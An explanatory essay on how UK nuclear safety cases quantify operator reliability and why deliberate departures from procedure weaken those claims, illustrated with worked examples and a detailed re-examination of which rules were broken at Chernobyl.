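# Deliberate departures from procedure and the limits of human reliability claims

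## What a nuclear safety case claims about people

A safety case is the documented argument, with evidence, that a facility or activity is safe enough to operate. Much of the argument for a nuclear plant concerns equipment, such as how often a pump breaks down. Some of it concerns people, because on most plants somebody has to notice a fault and act on it, or put a valve back in the right position after maintenance. The operating company may claim that this person will do so with a stated reliability. Human reliability analysis (HRA) involves identifying such actions, studying them and, where needed, putting numbers on them. The numbers usually rest on the assumption that the person is trying to follow the procedure. However, people knowingly departed from written rules at the Chernobyl power station in 1986 and at a uranium processing plant at Tokaimura, Japan, in 1999. It is hard to say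 how much weaker a human reliability claim becomes if the person may decide to do something else.

### Who writes the case and who assesses it

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, with a few exceptions, nobody in the United Kingdom may operate a nuclear installation without a site licence. The licence holder, called the licensee, is legally responsible for safety on the site. (UK guidance also uses "dutyholder", a broader term that also covers, for example, a company seeking approval for a reactor design.) The licensee writes and owns the safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's independent nuclear regulator, grants the licence, attaches conditions to it and assesses the safety case. Licence Condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Licence Condition 15 requires it to review the case periodically,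 normally with a thorough review at least every ten years.

ONR's current guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, replaced two older guides in June 2026 after a government review called for simpler documents. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the aim is to turn safety cases back into practical documents that staff use in running the plant. Inspectors look for an argument linking each claim to evidence. ONR reads only a sample, whose size depends on the size of the hazard, recent events at the plant and ONR's confidence in the way the licensee produces its cases. Inspectors also visit the plant to see whether it matches its description and whether staff follow the procedures.

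The case has to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a legal standard that comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Under ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the licensee starts from good practice in engineering and operation, then lists the options for reducing risk further. The licensee may reject an option only if it is less effective than the chosen one or if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety. The principles also set numerical targets. For accidents at a site that would kill 100 people or more, the upper level is 1 in 100,000 per year and the objective is 1 in 10 million per year. The duty to reduce risk continues after a licensee meets the objective.

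### From an alarm to a number

A hypothetical plant, with invented figures, has a tank of radioactive liquid that needs constant cooling. The main cooling pump stops, and an alarm sounds in the control room. An operator has thirty minutes before the liquid boils to open a valve that lets in reserve water. The licensee claims in its safety case that the operator will fail to do this on 1 occasion in 1,000.

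Under ONR's *Procedure Design and Administrative Controls* (2022), a licensee that proposes to rely on an operator should first show why nothing higher in ONR's order of preference is reasonably practicable. Passive features, which work without power, moving parts or anyone's intervention, come first in that order. Engineered systems that have to act come next, followed by administrative controls, which are safety measures that depend on what people do. Opening the valve is an administrative control because somebody has to turn it.

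Operating rules are the limits and conditions, derived from the safety case, within which a plant must be operated. For the invented plant, they might include a minimum quantity of water in the reserve supply, a requirement that the alarm be working whenever there is liquid in the tank, and the thirty-minute limit for the action. ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)* distinguishes these rules from operating instructions using the example of a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which staff handle plutonium through built-in gloves. The maximum number of cans allowed in the glovebox is an operating rule, while the procedure for moving cans in and out is an operating instruction. The steps for finding and opening the valve at the invented plant are likewise an instruction.

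Next, analysts break the task into steps: the operator hears the alarm, works out what has failed, decides what to do, goes to the valve, opens it and checks that water is flowing. They time the steps and compare the total with the time available. If thirty minutes are available and a walk-through takes eleven, the margin is nineteen. A walk-through on the real plant is better evidence than a discussion around a table with drawings, and for a difficult or novel task ONR may want a realistic simulation. The plant's own history helps show where people go wrong, but it is a poor basis on its own for a failure rate because staff may not report every failure.

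Analysts also record performance shaping factors, the conditions that make a task more or less reliable. These include time pressure, training, the layout of the alarm panel, the wording of the procedure and the number of people on shift. They can change during an event. A task that must be done in thirty minutes is harder with forty alarms sounding, a failed instrument and smoke in the corridor than with a single alarm.

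Analysts should estimate the human error probability (HEP) only after this work. The HEP is the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task when called on to do it. Analysts derive it from operating data or with a recognised estimation method, and adjust it for the performance shaping factors. Several of the checks in ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022) concern whether the figure is credible. A second analyst should arrive at a similar figure. An analyst who takes a figure from a database should show that the original task and its conditions were close enough to this one. An analyst who lowers the figure because the operator has plenty of time should be able to point to something within that time, such as a second alarm or a change of shift, that would make somebody notice the mistake.

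### Where the number enters the model

The HEP then goes into a probabilistic safety analysis (PSA), a model that combines equipment failures and human failures to estimate how often accidents occur. PSA relies mainly on two kinds of diagram. An event tree traces what can follow the fault, branching into success and failure at each safeguard. A fault tree works backwards from the unwanted outcome to everything that could produce it.

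For the invented plant, the event tree begins with the pump stopping, which happens once in 100 years, or 0.01 times a year. At the next branch the reserve cooling either arrives within thirty minutes or does not. A fault tree supplies the probability for that branch. Reserve cooling fails if the alarm does not sound (say 0.0001), or the operator does not open the valve in time (0.001), or the valve sticks (0.0002). Any one of these is enough, so with numbers this small the analyst can simply add them:

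0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.0002 = 0.0013

0.01 per year × 0.0013 = 0.000013 per year

The liquid therefore boils about once in 77,000 years, and the operator accounts for roughly three quarters of that risk. If the operator's true chance of failure were 1 in 10, and nothing else changed, the liquid would boil about once in 1,000 years, and no improvement to the alarm or the valve could offset the increase.

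Licensees sometimes assume that the operator always fails, setting the human error probability (HEP) to 1. If the plant still meets its targets, they conclude that a detailed study of the operator is unnecessary. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is wary of this argument. It works only if the analysts have found every human error that matters, and it gives nobody a reason to make the task easier. It may also encourage a culture that accepts errors because equipment is expected to prevent harm. Inspectors should still ask for evidence that a person can do the task.

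Opening the valve is a response to a fault, but people can also fail before a fault or cause one, and ONR sorts human actions by this timing:

- Type A actions come before any fault, during maintenance, testing or calibration. A technician who sets a temperature sensor wrongly leaves behind an alarm that will not sound, and nobody may find out until the pump stops.
- Type B actions start the fault, as when an operator switches off the wrong pump.
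- Type C actions respond to it.

ONR expects licensees to consider how not only operators but also engineers, analysts, managers and directors affect safety, including those who never work directly on the plant.

Human actions are dependent when one failure makes another more likely, or when a shared condition such as heavy workload makes several failures more likely. If an operator and a supervisor each fail 1 time in 1,000, dependence makes the chance that both fail higher than 1 in a million. A human performance limiting value sets a minimum for the combined failure probability in a sequence of events, even when multiplying the individual probabilities gives a smaller number. Any single or combined probability below 1 in 100,000 is a reason for inspectors to examine the analysis more closely.

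After accepting the claim, the licensee has to keep it true for as long as the plant runs. ONR regards it as good practice to keep an operator schedule, which lists every human action the safety case relies on, the faults for which the licensee claims each action, the equipment it needs and the training that covers it. An engineer who wants to move the valve to another room can then see that the thirty-minute claim depends on the valve's location.

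### The claim as an argument

The argument behind the 1 in 1,000 has three premises:

1. The action is feasible. The alarm gives enough information, the operator can reach the valve, and thirty minutes is long enough.
2. The person is able to do it. The operator has the training, is fit for duty, and makes slips and misreadings no more often than the analysis allows.
3. The person intends to do it. On hearing the alarm, the operator sets out to follow the procedure.

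If all three hold, the operator will open the valve in time in at least 999 cases out of 1,000. Nearly all of the work described supports the first two. Walk-throughs and timings bear on feasibility, and the study of training, workload and layout bears mainly on ability. ONR counts an action as "substantiated" when there is evidence that it is feasible and sufficiently reliable. Reliability could in principle include willingness, but the three quantities that ONR expects from the numerical work are HEPs for single actions, HEPs adjusted for dependence, and limiting values. None of them estimates how often an operator decides not to follow the procedure. The limiting value partly allows for such decisions, since one of ONR's reasons for it is that organisational and cultural factors can weaken several actions together. But it is only a lower limit on a joint HEP, and analysts do not set it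 by finding out what people choose to do.

The guidance does address intention. ONR's assessment principles allow a licensee to claim an operator action as part of a safety measure only if there is sufficient time, adequate information and suitable training, and, at an existing plant, if written procedures exist "and compliance with them is assured". An analyst can check the time and information on a walk-through, and the training in the records. Assured compliance, which is the third premise, is much harder to demonstrate, because an operator who follows the procedure perfectly in front of an analyst may not do so at four in the morning. ONR also expects analysts to look for violations, which are deliberate but not malicious departures from a rule, but listing possible violations does not show how likely they are.

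A little algebra shows how much depends on this. Let *p* be the chance that the operator fails while trying to open the valve, and *q* the chance that the operator decides not to open it in time. The total chance of failure is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*

With *p* at 0.001 and *q* at 0.0001, the total is about 0.0011, and the claim is hardly affected. With *q* at 0.01, the total is about 0.011, or 1 failure in 91, which is eleven times worse than the licensee claimed. The third premise therefore allows some deliberate departures, as long as *q* is small compared with *p*. This condition is harder to meet when the licensee claims a lower failure probability. A clearer alarm panel and better drills will reduce *p* but may leave *q* unchanged.

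A *q* of 0.01 is easy to imagine. Suppose the reserve water spoils the contents of the tank, and the alarm has sounded falsely six times this month. An operator who waits to see whether the alarm clears may be competent, well trained and acting in good faith. The supervisor, who remembers the same six alarms, may well agree to wait, so a second person adds less protection than the model assumes. The 1 in 1,000 in the safety case is only *p*, the failure rate of a person trying to do the task as written.

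## Errors, violations and sabotage

An operator may leave the reserve valve shut through an error or by choice. ONR defines a human error as an unintended action or decision that departs from an accepted standard. A violation, by contrast, is deliberate but not malicious. Two questions sort most cases: did the person intend to depart from the rule, and did the person intend harm? Suppose the procedure at the invented plant tells the operator to go to the valve as soon as the alarm sounds. The answers would then be:

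| Kind | Departure intended? | Harm intended? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | No | No | The operator turns the wrong one of two similar valves. |
| Lapse | No | No | A technician forgets to refill the reserve tank after a test. |
| Mistake | No | No | The operator misreads the alarms and follows the procedure for a different fault. |
| Violation | Yes | No | The operator knows the procedure but waits to see whether the alarm clears. |
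| Sabotage | Yes | Yes | The operator leaves the valve shut so that the liquid will boil. |

A mistake can resemble a violation because the person acts on purpose. Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009), in *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis*, give an example from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The operators believed that the reactor's cooling system was filling up completely with water, so they deliberately shut off the emergency cooling, thinking that the situation called for it. Read literally, ONR's definition of error would exclude this case because the action was intentional. A clearer test is whether the person intended to depart from procedure.

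HPOG's *Managing Human Failures*, guidance for the oil and gas industry, warns that people often misclassify a mistake as a violation when the worker never learned the safe method. Disciplining that worker does not correct the poor training.

Much of this vocabulary comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose interest in violations began with the Chernobyl accident. Reason (2008) writes in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* that error rates vary little with age or sex over a working life. The people most likely to bend rules are young men with a high opinion of their own skill, who may be experienced and no more prone to error than their colleagues. A licensee that selects and trains operators to make few errors may therefore do little to reduce violations.

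### Kinds of violation

A routine violation is a shortcut that has become a habit. Reason compares it to the muddy tracks people make across a city park when they ignore the landscape architect's paths. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety in most British workplaces, points out in *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) that new workers can pick up such a shortcut without realising that it is wrong. The same act may therefore be a violation when an experienced worker does it and an error when a new worker does.

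People commit optimising violations for personal reasons, such as excitement or relief from boredom. Ships' officers have steered needlessly close to other vessels to show off their skill, which contributed to several collisions. HSE leaves optimising violations out of its classification.

Situational violations, which Reason also calls necessary violations, occur when the workplace makes it hard or impossible to do the job within the rules. His example is the coupling of wagons in British Rail's shunting yards. An engine would push a set of wagons slowly towards some stationary ones. The Rule Book required the shunter to wait until the wagons had stopped before getting between them to connect them. Sometimes, however, the shackle was too short to reach except at the moment of contact, when the impact squeezed the buffers together, so the shunter had to be between the wagons while they were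 still moving. In the years before 1994, several shunters died between the buffers. British Rail commissioned Free's research on the problem, *The Role of Procedural Violations in Railway Accidents* (1994).

Reason explains how a rule book can come to forbid actions that a job requires. After each accident somebody adds a prohibition, which shrinks the range of permitted actions, while the range needed to finish the job may stay the same.

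Exceptional violations happen in rare or unfamiliar circumstances. For example, two people are inspecting an oil pipeline when one jumps into the inspection pit and collapses in hydrogen sulphide fumes. The other has been trained to stay out and radio for help, but jumps in and collapses too. Reason says this has happened several times, with fatal results. Both he and HSE class the operators' final actions at Chernobyl as exceptional violations.

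A violation can change from one kind to another. A shunter who first stays between the wagons because the shackle is short may find that staying there is quicker with every wagon, and the violation then becomes routine.

A violation can also be a mistake. Reason calls this a "misvention", short for "mistaken circumvention", in which someone deliberately breaks a sound rule after misjudging the danger. His main example is again Chernobyl, where the operators switched off safety systems, apparently without understanding the physics of the reactor. Willingness to break the rule is only part of the cause of a misvention, and a person who understood the hazard might have stopped, so HSE recommends more training for abnormal situations. However, *Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016) warns that training can strengthen people's feeling that they are competent enough to do without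 the procedure.

### Costs, benefits and penalties

Reason describes the decision to violate a procedure as a balance sheet of the benefits a person expects and the possible harms. A violation can make the job easier, quicker or more exciting, get it done on time, and make the person look skilled or tough. It can also lead to an accident, injury, damage, expensive repairs, punishment, the loss of a job or promotion, or the disapproval of friends. The benefits are usually immediate, while the harms seem remote and an accident unlikely.

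*The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations* (Mascini, 2005) includes a repairman's account of a deliberate violation at a Dutch coke factory. He had been working on an oven in a hall full of gas pipes, with the required fire hoses and two extinguishers. After moving the equipment to another oven, he found that two bolts on the first still needed grinding. He told his workmate that he was not going to drag everything back. In general, he said, he broke rules secretly when following them might mean overtime, and he reckoned that nobody would see.

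Reason would rather make compliance more attractive than raise the penalties, and a calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose a shortcut saves 20 minutes, the penalty is a day's pay, and the chance of getting caught is 1 in 100. If a working day is 480 minutes, the expected penalty is equivalent to 4.8 minutes of work. Doubling the penalty raises this to 9.6 minutes, which is still less than the time saved. If the employer instead improves the approved method so that the shortcut saves only 4 minutes, the original expected penalty exceeds the saving. Raising the chance of detection to 1 in 20 would also work, since the expected penalty would then be 24 minutes.

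Few people calculate like this, and routine violators may hardly think about the rule at all. Habitual violators also tend to underestimate the danger, according to Reason's research on drivers. Still, the balance sheet helps explain how managers influence violations without ordering any. Human Factors 101 (2016), a practitioner's website, observes that when managers ignore improvised shortcuts, staff conclude that management wants speed.

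HSE's *Improving compliance with safety critical procedures* addressed a gap in the advice available to managers. Specialists had classified and quantified accidental errors but had offered little practical help with deliberate breaches. The later *Techniques for addressing rule violations in the offshore industries* (2000), also from HSE, aimed to give non-specialists a way to find the reasons behind violations. HSE's general guidance recommends removing unnecessary rules, explaining the others and involving the workforce in writing them. Its list of design features that encourage violations includes awkward controls, uncomfortable protective equipment and frequent false alarms, which were the problem at the invented plant. HSE also recommends routine monitoring to catch more of the routine violations, so it puts more emphasis on detection than Reason does.

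Reason's preference has gained support in industry. In 2020 the Energy Institute, a professional body, changed the name of its tool from "Managing rule breaking" to *Making compliance easier*. *Making compliance easier* is based on the view that workers mean well and that some jobs cannot be done within the rules.

### The study of 182 offshore workers

Reason's main evidence against relying on punishment is a 1996 study of North Sea oil and gas workers by Verschuur, Hudson and Parker. They tested whether four factors could predict how much a worker violated:

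- Expectation: whether the worker expects to have to bend the rules to get the work done.
- Powerfulness: whether the worker feels skilled and experienced enough to manage without following the procedure closely.
- Opportunity: whether the worker sees chances for shortcuts or for doing the job better.
- Planning: how well somebody has planned the work in advance.

Together the four factors explained 64 per cent of the variance in violating, though Hudson and colleagues give 62 per cent elsewhere in the same paper. Variance measures how much the workers differed from one another, so differences on the four factors accounted for nearly two thirds of the differences in violating. This does not mean that the factors caused 64 per cent of violations. A rival model based on supervision and punishment explained 20 per cent of the variance, and adding it to the four factors raised the total only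 to 67 per cent.

There are good reasons to discount the 64 per cent. The workers reported both their own violations and their attitudes, and someone who is frank about one is likely to be frank about the other. Expectation also overlaps with the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Reason defines it as a person's estimate of how likely he or she is to do something "such as violating", and people who often break rules will expect to do so again. The underlying document was a report for Shell. Reason describes the participants as 182 operators on one platform, whereas Hudson and colleagues say they were operators and supervisors "offshore in the North Sea", and the report's title names two companies, NAM and Shell Expro. There may have been several platforms, but the sample came from one industry in one region.

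The 20 per cent for supervision and punishment needs similar caution. Hudson and colleagues say these factors predicted little because Shell had already dealt with them, so extra effort would not help much. If nearly everyone works under close supervision, differences in supervision cannot explain why some people violate more than others. A site with hardly any supervision might get different results. The study supports improving planning and procedures at a well-supervised site, but it does not show that supervision is unimportant.

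The more useful finding for a human reliability claim may be that good intentions predicted little about behaviour. The offshore workers did not want to break rules but broke them anyway. Hudson and colleagues therefore advise asking people what they expect to have to do rather than what they intend to do, because their answer about intentions is predictable. An operator's sincere promise to follow the procedure gives only weak support to the third premise of the safety case.

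A clean record is also weak evidence that someone will follow the rules. In an earlier offshore survey by Hudson and Verschuur, 56 per cent of respondents reported no major history of violation, but the attitudes of about three in five of that group suggested they would have little difficulty breaking a rule if the occasion arose.

### Whose violation is it?

ONR's definition works best when there is one rule and the worker knows it and can follow it. Other cases take more care, and it helps to separate whether someone committed a violation from whether they are to blame. Mascini would blame a rule-breaker only if the person took a risk deliberately and was free to avoid it, and someone can commit a violation without meeting both conditions.

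A worker who breaks a rule they never knew has made an error, because nobody can deliberately break an unknown rule. Hudson and colleagues call such cases "unintentional violations" because organisations need to prevent them too, but they accept that a violation in the strict sense is deliberate. If a supervisor knew that the worker was untrained and assigned the job in breach of the site's training rules, the supervisor committed a violation.

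**A rule that cannot be followed.** Some rules demand a result that nobody can guarantee. A worker who slips despite an instruction not to slip has not chosen to depart from it, so there is no violation. The shunter, by contrast, could have refused to couple the wagons. He deliberately stood between them and so committed a violation, though it is doubtful that he was free in Mascini's sense. The railway had given him a job that he could not do within its rules. His managers also committed a violation only if they knowingly broke a rule that applied to them, such as a duty to provide a workable method.

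Suppose one instruction at a plant tells the operator to open a valve at once, another forbids anyone to enter the valve room alone, and no one else is on shift. An operator who sees the conflict must break one of the rules, either by going in alone or by waiting for a colleague. Either choice is technically a violation by the operator, but the fault lies with whoever issued both instructions, probably in error.

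When a worker knowingly breaks a rule on a manager's orders, both commit a violation. Fear of dismissal may excuse the worker, but the act is still a violation. If the rules allow the manager to grant a waiver and the manager does so properly, nobody has broken them. Hudson and colleagues recommend a similar technique, called "direct management", for varying procedures as circumstances demand.

When a company manual breaks the licence, staff who follow it in good faith commit no violation, because it is the only procedure they know. The managers who approved it committed a violation if they knew that it broke the licence, and made an error if they had misread the licence. The company is in breach either way. The operator of the Tokaimura plant had approved shortcuts of this sort. An inspector who only compared the work with such a manual would find nothing wrong.

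Forester and colleagues explain that people in the nuclear industry often call a deliberate departure from procedure a "circumvention", because "violation" already means a breach of law or regulation there. If a manual is itself unlawful, there can be a violation in the legal sense even when staff follow the manual and so commit no circumvention.

### Less room for a later error

Breaking a rule need not cause harm by itself, but Reason argues that it leaves less room for a later error. Someone driving at 100 mph may come to no harm until they misjudge a distance, and neither may a railway shunter standing between wagons until he misjudges their movement. The later error can also be somebody else's. Hudson and colleagues describe a maintenance job that should begin with a test for flammable gas. Skipping the test may do no harm until a colleague, who assumes that the area is safe, drops a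 steel hammer and makes a spark. They argue that people who break a rule nearly always count on everyone else to do the right thing.

In a survey of 1,656 drivers by Parker, Reason and two colleagues, those who reported more violations had more accidents, even after allowing for age, sex and exposure to traffic. Self-reported errors and lapses did not predict accidents. The comparison is not quite fair, because people probably remember their deliberate acts better than their moments of inattention.

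The same thing can happen at the invented plant, where the operator has nineteen minutes to spare. Suppose the operator waits fifteen minutes to see whether the alarm clears, then goes to the valve with only four minutes to spare. The operator has not decided to let the liquid boil, so the wait does not count towards *q*, the chance of deciding not to open the valve in time. But a wrong turn that adds five minutes, which would have been harmless without the wait, now makes the water arrive too late. The violation has increased *p*, the chance of failing while trying, which the analysts estimated for someone who set off when the alarm sounded.

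## Which rules were broken at Chernobyl

Reason and HSE both class the last actions of the Chernobyl operators as violations. Whether that is right depends on the plant's rules in April 1986, and the two main international reports differ on what those were. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote both reports, and the IAEA published them. *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, blamed "wilful violations of procedure" in combination with features of the reactor. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, withdrew several of the accusations and put more weight on the reactor's design.

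### The turbine test

Unit 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet reactor in which water boils in vertical tubes running through a large stack of graphite. The steam drives two turbines. Pumps keep the water moving, and if the plant lost its outside electricity supply, they would have to wait for emergency diesel generators to start. The designers hoped to power the pumps during that wait with a turbine, which is heavy enough to keep spinning for a while after the steam stops, so its generator can go on producing current as it slows down. The test was meant to show that this current could run an emergency cooling pump for 40 to 50 seconds. Some of the main circulating pumps were used as the load in place of the emergency pump.

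The method was part of the plant's safety design, but it had not been tested when unit 4 went into service in December 1983. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2016), the 1986 test was the fourth attempt. In earlier tests the voltage had dropped too quickly.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, drew up the test programme and later described the night in Nuclear Engineering International (1991). Under the programme, the staff were to lower the reactor's heat output from its full 3,200 megawatts to between 700 and 1,000, and disconnect the emergency core cooling system so that it would not start by accident. Turbine 8 would power four of the eight main pumps, and the grid would power the other four. The staff would then shut off the steam to the turbine.

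### The night of 25 to 26 April

The staff began to reduce power at 01:06 on 25 April and had reached half power before 04:00. They took turbine 7 out of service at 13:05 and disconnected the emergency cooling at 14:00. The grid controller in Kiev then asked them to postpone the test because, according to Dyatlov, another power plant was late in starting. Unit 4 went on supplying electricity for nine hours with its emergency cooling disconnected.

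The power reduction resumed at 23:10, and a new shift took over at midnight. The test had originally been the job of a different crew, as David Mosey points out in a Nuclear Engineering International extract from his book *Reactor Accidents*.

At 00:28, with the reactor at about 500 MW, the operator switched from one automatic control system to another and the power fell to 30 MW. INSAG blamed operator error in 1986 but no longer did so in 1992, and the cause remains unclear. The fall made the reactor harder to handle because xenon-135, a by-product of the chain reaction that absorbs neutrons, builds up after a reduction in power. The operators had to pull more control rods out of the core to raise the power again. By about 01:00 they had steadied the reactor at 200 MW, roughly 6 per cent of full power, and Dyatlov decided to run the test there.

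The operators started the seventh and eighth pumps at 01:03 and 01:07. At 01:23:04 they closed the steam valves, and turbine 8 began to slow down together with the four pumps it was powering. For the next half minute the instruments recorded nothing alarming. The flow of water fell by 10 to 15 per cent, and the power did not rise.

At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sends the control rods into the core. Alarms for high and rapidly rising power came on three seconds later. Six seconds after that, an alarm indicated a ruptured fuel channel. Explosions wrecked the reactor and the building around it. Two people died from their injuries almost at once. By Mosey's count, another 29 died as an immediate consequence of the accident.

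### What INSAG changed its mind about

Soviet scientists said in Vienna in August 1986 that the main cause of the accident was "an extremely improbable combination of violations of instructions and operating ...". INSAG wrote its first report during the following week, largely from what the scientists had told it, and could not check the alleged violations against the plant's rules. Its source for the supposed ban on running the reactor below 700 MW, for instance, was conversation with Soviet experts.

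Some Soviet specialists had already reached a different view. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute, the scientific body behind the RBMK, wrote to his director that the design of the core had caused the accident, not the operators' actions. In 1991 a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg compared the staff's actions with the written procedures. INSAG-7 includes the commission's report as an annex, though INSAG and the commission disagree on some points.

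The table also covers the steam drums, the vessels in which steam separates from water.

| Alleged violation | Verdict in INSAG-1 | Rule against it, according to INSAG-7 | Contribution to the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the emergency core cooling | Breach of a safety principle | None in principle: the chief engineer could authorise it, and did. The commission found one procedure that forbade it and another that allowed it. | None |
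| Blocking the signal that shuts down the reactor when both turbines stop | "Key violation"; the signal would have saved the reactor | None. Procedures required the block at low power. | None. The signal might have set off the explosion sooner. |
| Running at 200 MW | Major violation of a ban on continuous running below 700 MW | No such ban existed, but the test programme called for more power. | Yes. The reactor was less stable at low power. |
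| Running eight pumps with a high flow | Violation of flow limits | None against using eight pumps, but the flow in some of them was over the limit. | Disputed. INSAG thought it made the core more sensitive; the commission thought it may have hindered the power surge. |
| Keeping too few control rods in reserve | Violation; the operator ignored a printout | Yes. The staff had to shut down when the reserve fell to 15 rods. | Yes |
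| Changing the steam-drum protection | Serious violation | Partly. The new pressure setting was within the rules. The staff should have reset the water-level protection, but a second level of protection still worked. | None |

The most striking reversal concerns the turbine signal. In 1986 INSAG thought the signal would have shut the reactor down safely when the test began. In fact, it would have inserted the same rods into the same core, 36 seconds earlier than the engineer did by pressing the button.

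INSAG still faulted the operators. It thought that disconnecting the emergency cooling for so long showed a poor attitude to safety, even though the disconnection had no effect on the accident. Its harshest criticism was that when the reactor did not return to the planned power, the staff changed the test conditions on the spot instead of stopping to have the change reviewed. This criticism does not depend on what the staff knew about the physics, because they could see that the plant was not in the state the test programme described.

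### Why the rod reserve mattered

A reactor's power depends on how many neutrons split uranium atoms. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split atoms, while water absorbs some of them. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the chain reaction speeds up and the extra heat makes more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, the "voids" being bubbles of steam. Hotter fuel has the opposite effect and slows the reaction. At full power the fuel effect was stronger, but according to INSAG-1 the steam effect was stronger below about 20 per cent of full power, or 640 MW. At low power, a small increase in heat produces much more steam by volume than at full power.

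Control rods absorb neutrons. The reserve, or operating reactivity margin, is the amount of absorption still available from rods inside the core, measured in standard rods. At 01:22:30 it was about eight rods. With little absorber left in the core, the steam effect was stronger than usual. The rods outside the core were also badly placed to stop a surge, because they needed 18 seconds to insert fully.

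The design of the rods made this much worse. A 4.5-metre length of graphite hung below most of them to keep water out of the space that the rod had left. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed the lower column of water out of the core. That water had been absorbing neutrons, so a shutdown first increased the power at the bottom of the core. A rod moving at 0.4 metres per second takes about three seconds to travel 1.25 metres, which fits the timing of the first alarms.

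The absorbing part of each rod was entering at the top, but it did little to slow the reaction at the bottom. The core was so large, and had so much xenon in the middle, that its upper and lower halves behaved almost like separate reactors. The effect would have been small if only a few rods had been withdrawn, but on the night of the test nearly all of them were out, and they came down together. In one set of calculations that the commission cites, power rose by a factor of several tens in about five seconds. By then the steam effect was adding to the surge.

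Nobody knows for certain what started the surge. INSAG thought the rods were probably decisive but that the slowing pumps may have contributed, while the commission named pressing the button as the initiating event.

### What the operators could know

The procedures required the staff to get the chief engineer's permission to continue with a reserve of fewer than 26 rods, and to shut the reactor down immediately at 15. However, they treated the reserve as a means of spreading the power evenly through the core. They did not explain that the emergency shutdown depended on it or list it among the important operating parameters. One design document gave the minimum as 10 rods.

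The designers knew more about the danger than the operators did. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had revealed the fault in the rods in 1983, and Mosey adds that tests at Chernobyl unit 4 also revealed it. In 1984 the chief design organisation told all RBMK plants that it intended to allow no more than 150 rods to be fully out of the core at once, but it never imposed the limit. Somebody at Chernobyl may therefore have had a warning, but the procedures did not change, and the commission concluded that operators at RBMK plants had no idea of the danger.

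The reserve was also hard to measure. The control room had no instrument for it, and the computer that calculated it was some 50 metres from the control desk. The calculation took 10 to 15 minutes according to INSAG-7 and about five according to Dyatlov, and either is too slow when conditions are changing. The commission found that the figure of eight rods came from a magnetic tape that specialists analysed at another plant after the accident. INSAG had originally believed that the operator saw from a printout just before the test that the reserve was too low, and carried on.

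If an operator had discovered at 01:20 that the reserve was down to eight rods and had immediately shut down the reactor, as the procedures required, it would probably still have exploded. The commission thought, subject to further study, that from about 00:30 nobody could have used the emergency shutdown without damaging the core. The best chance to stop was at 00:28, before the staff pulled out more rods to recover the power.

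The reactor could have reached this state without any departure from procedure. In the commission's example, an RBMK is at full power with a permitted reserve of 26 rods when an electrical fault makes the automatic system cut the power to between 200 and 300 MW. Within about an hour, xenon could bring the reserve below 15 rods, and an attempt to shut down could then cause the same accident.

### Dyatlov's reply

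Dyatlov was in the control room, suffered severe burns and radiation injuries, and was in prison from December 1986 until October 1990. In his 1991 article he called the design of the RBMK "the sole reason" for the accident. In 1995 he replied to INSAG-7 in Nuclear Engineering International, objecting that INSAG still blamed the staff for failing to make up for design errors nobody had told them about.

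He admits that the staff overlooked the fall in the reserve from 15 rods to eight but argues that it made little difference. Using figures that N. Laletin published in 1993, he reckons that a change of 25 rods alters the steam effect by 0.5 percentage points. Seven rods would then account for:

7/25 × 0.5 = 0.14 percentage points

The steam effect was already between 2.5 and 3 per cent, so on these figures the missing rods increased it by only about a twentieth. He also denies that 700 MW had anything to do with safety. He says that he wrote it into the programme because he expected to test steam valves first, which takes a lot of power, and that he later settled for 200 MW because it was enough for the turbine test. He says the engineer pressed the shutdown button in a calm control room because the work was finished.

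Dyatlov had been convicted over the accident, and he had made the decision to test at 200 MW, so he had a strong motive to play down the staff's role. But other evidence supports much of his account. The commission agreed with him about the missing ban on low power, the turbine signal and the faulty rods, and the plant's records show no surge before the engineer pressed the button. The commission could not establish why the engineer pressed it. Dyatlov's explanation is still only testimony, although it fits the records and he names two other witnesses.

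Dyatlov's arithmetic about the seven rods is weaker. It covers only the steam effect and leaves out the harm that withdrawn rods did when they were reinserted, which he had described in 1991. It is also unclear whether he chose 200 MW freely, because INSAG and Mosey both say that the staff could not get the power back to the planned level. If Dyatlov is right that he chose it, his departure from the programme was more deliberate than INSAG supposed.

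"The sole reason" also goes too far. Other RBMK reactors had the same faults and did not explode, so the state the staff had put unit 4 in must have mattered. Still, that state was dangerous only because of the design, and Dyatlov has good reason to say that a reactor should not be able to explode because its operators have lost track of a number.

### Which departures were violations?

The staff disconnected the emergency cooling because the approved programme required it, and the chief engineer had agreed. This was closer to a waiver than to a violation, although the programme did not provide for nine more hours of electricity production with the cooling disconnected. Running eight pumps and blocking the turbine signal broke no rule. Running the test at 200 MW violated the test programme, deliberately by Dyatlov's own account, although the operating rules permitted that power.

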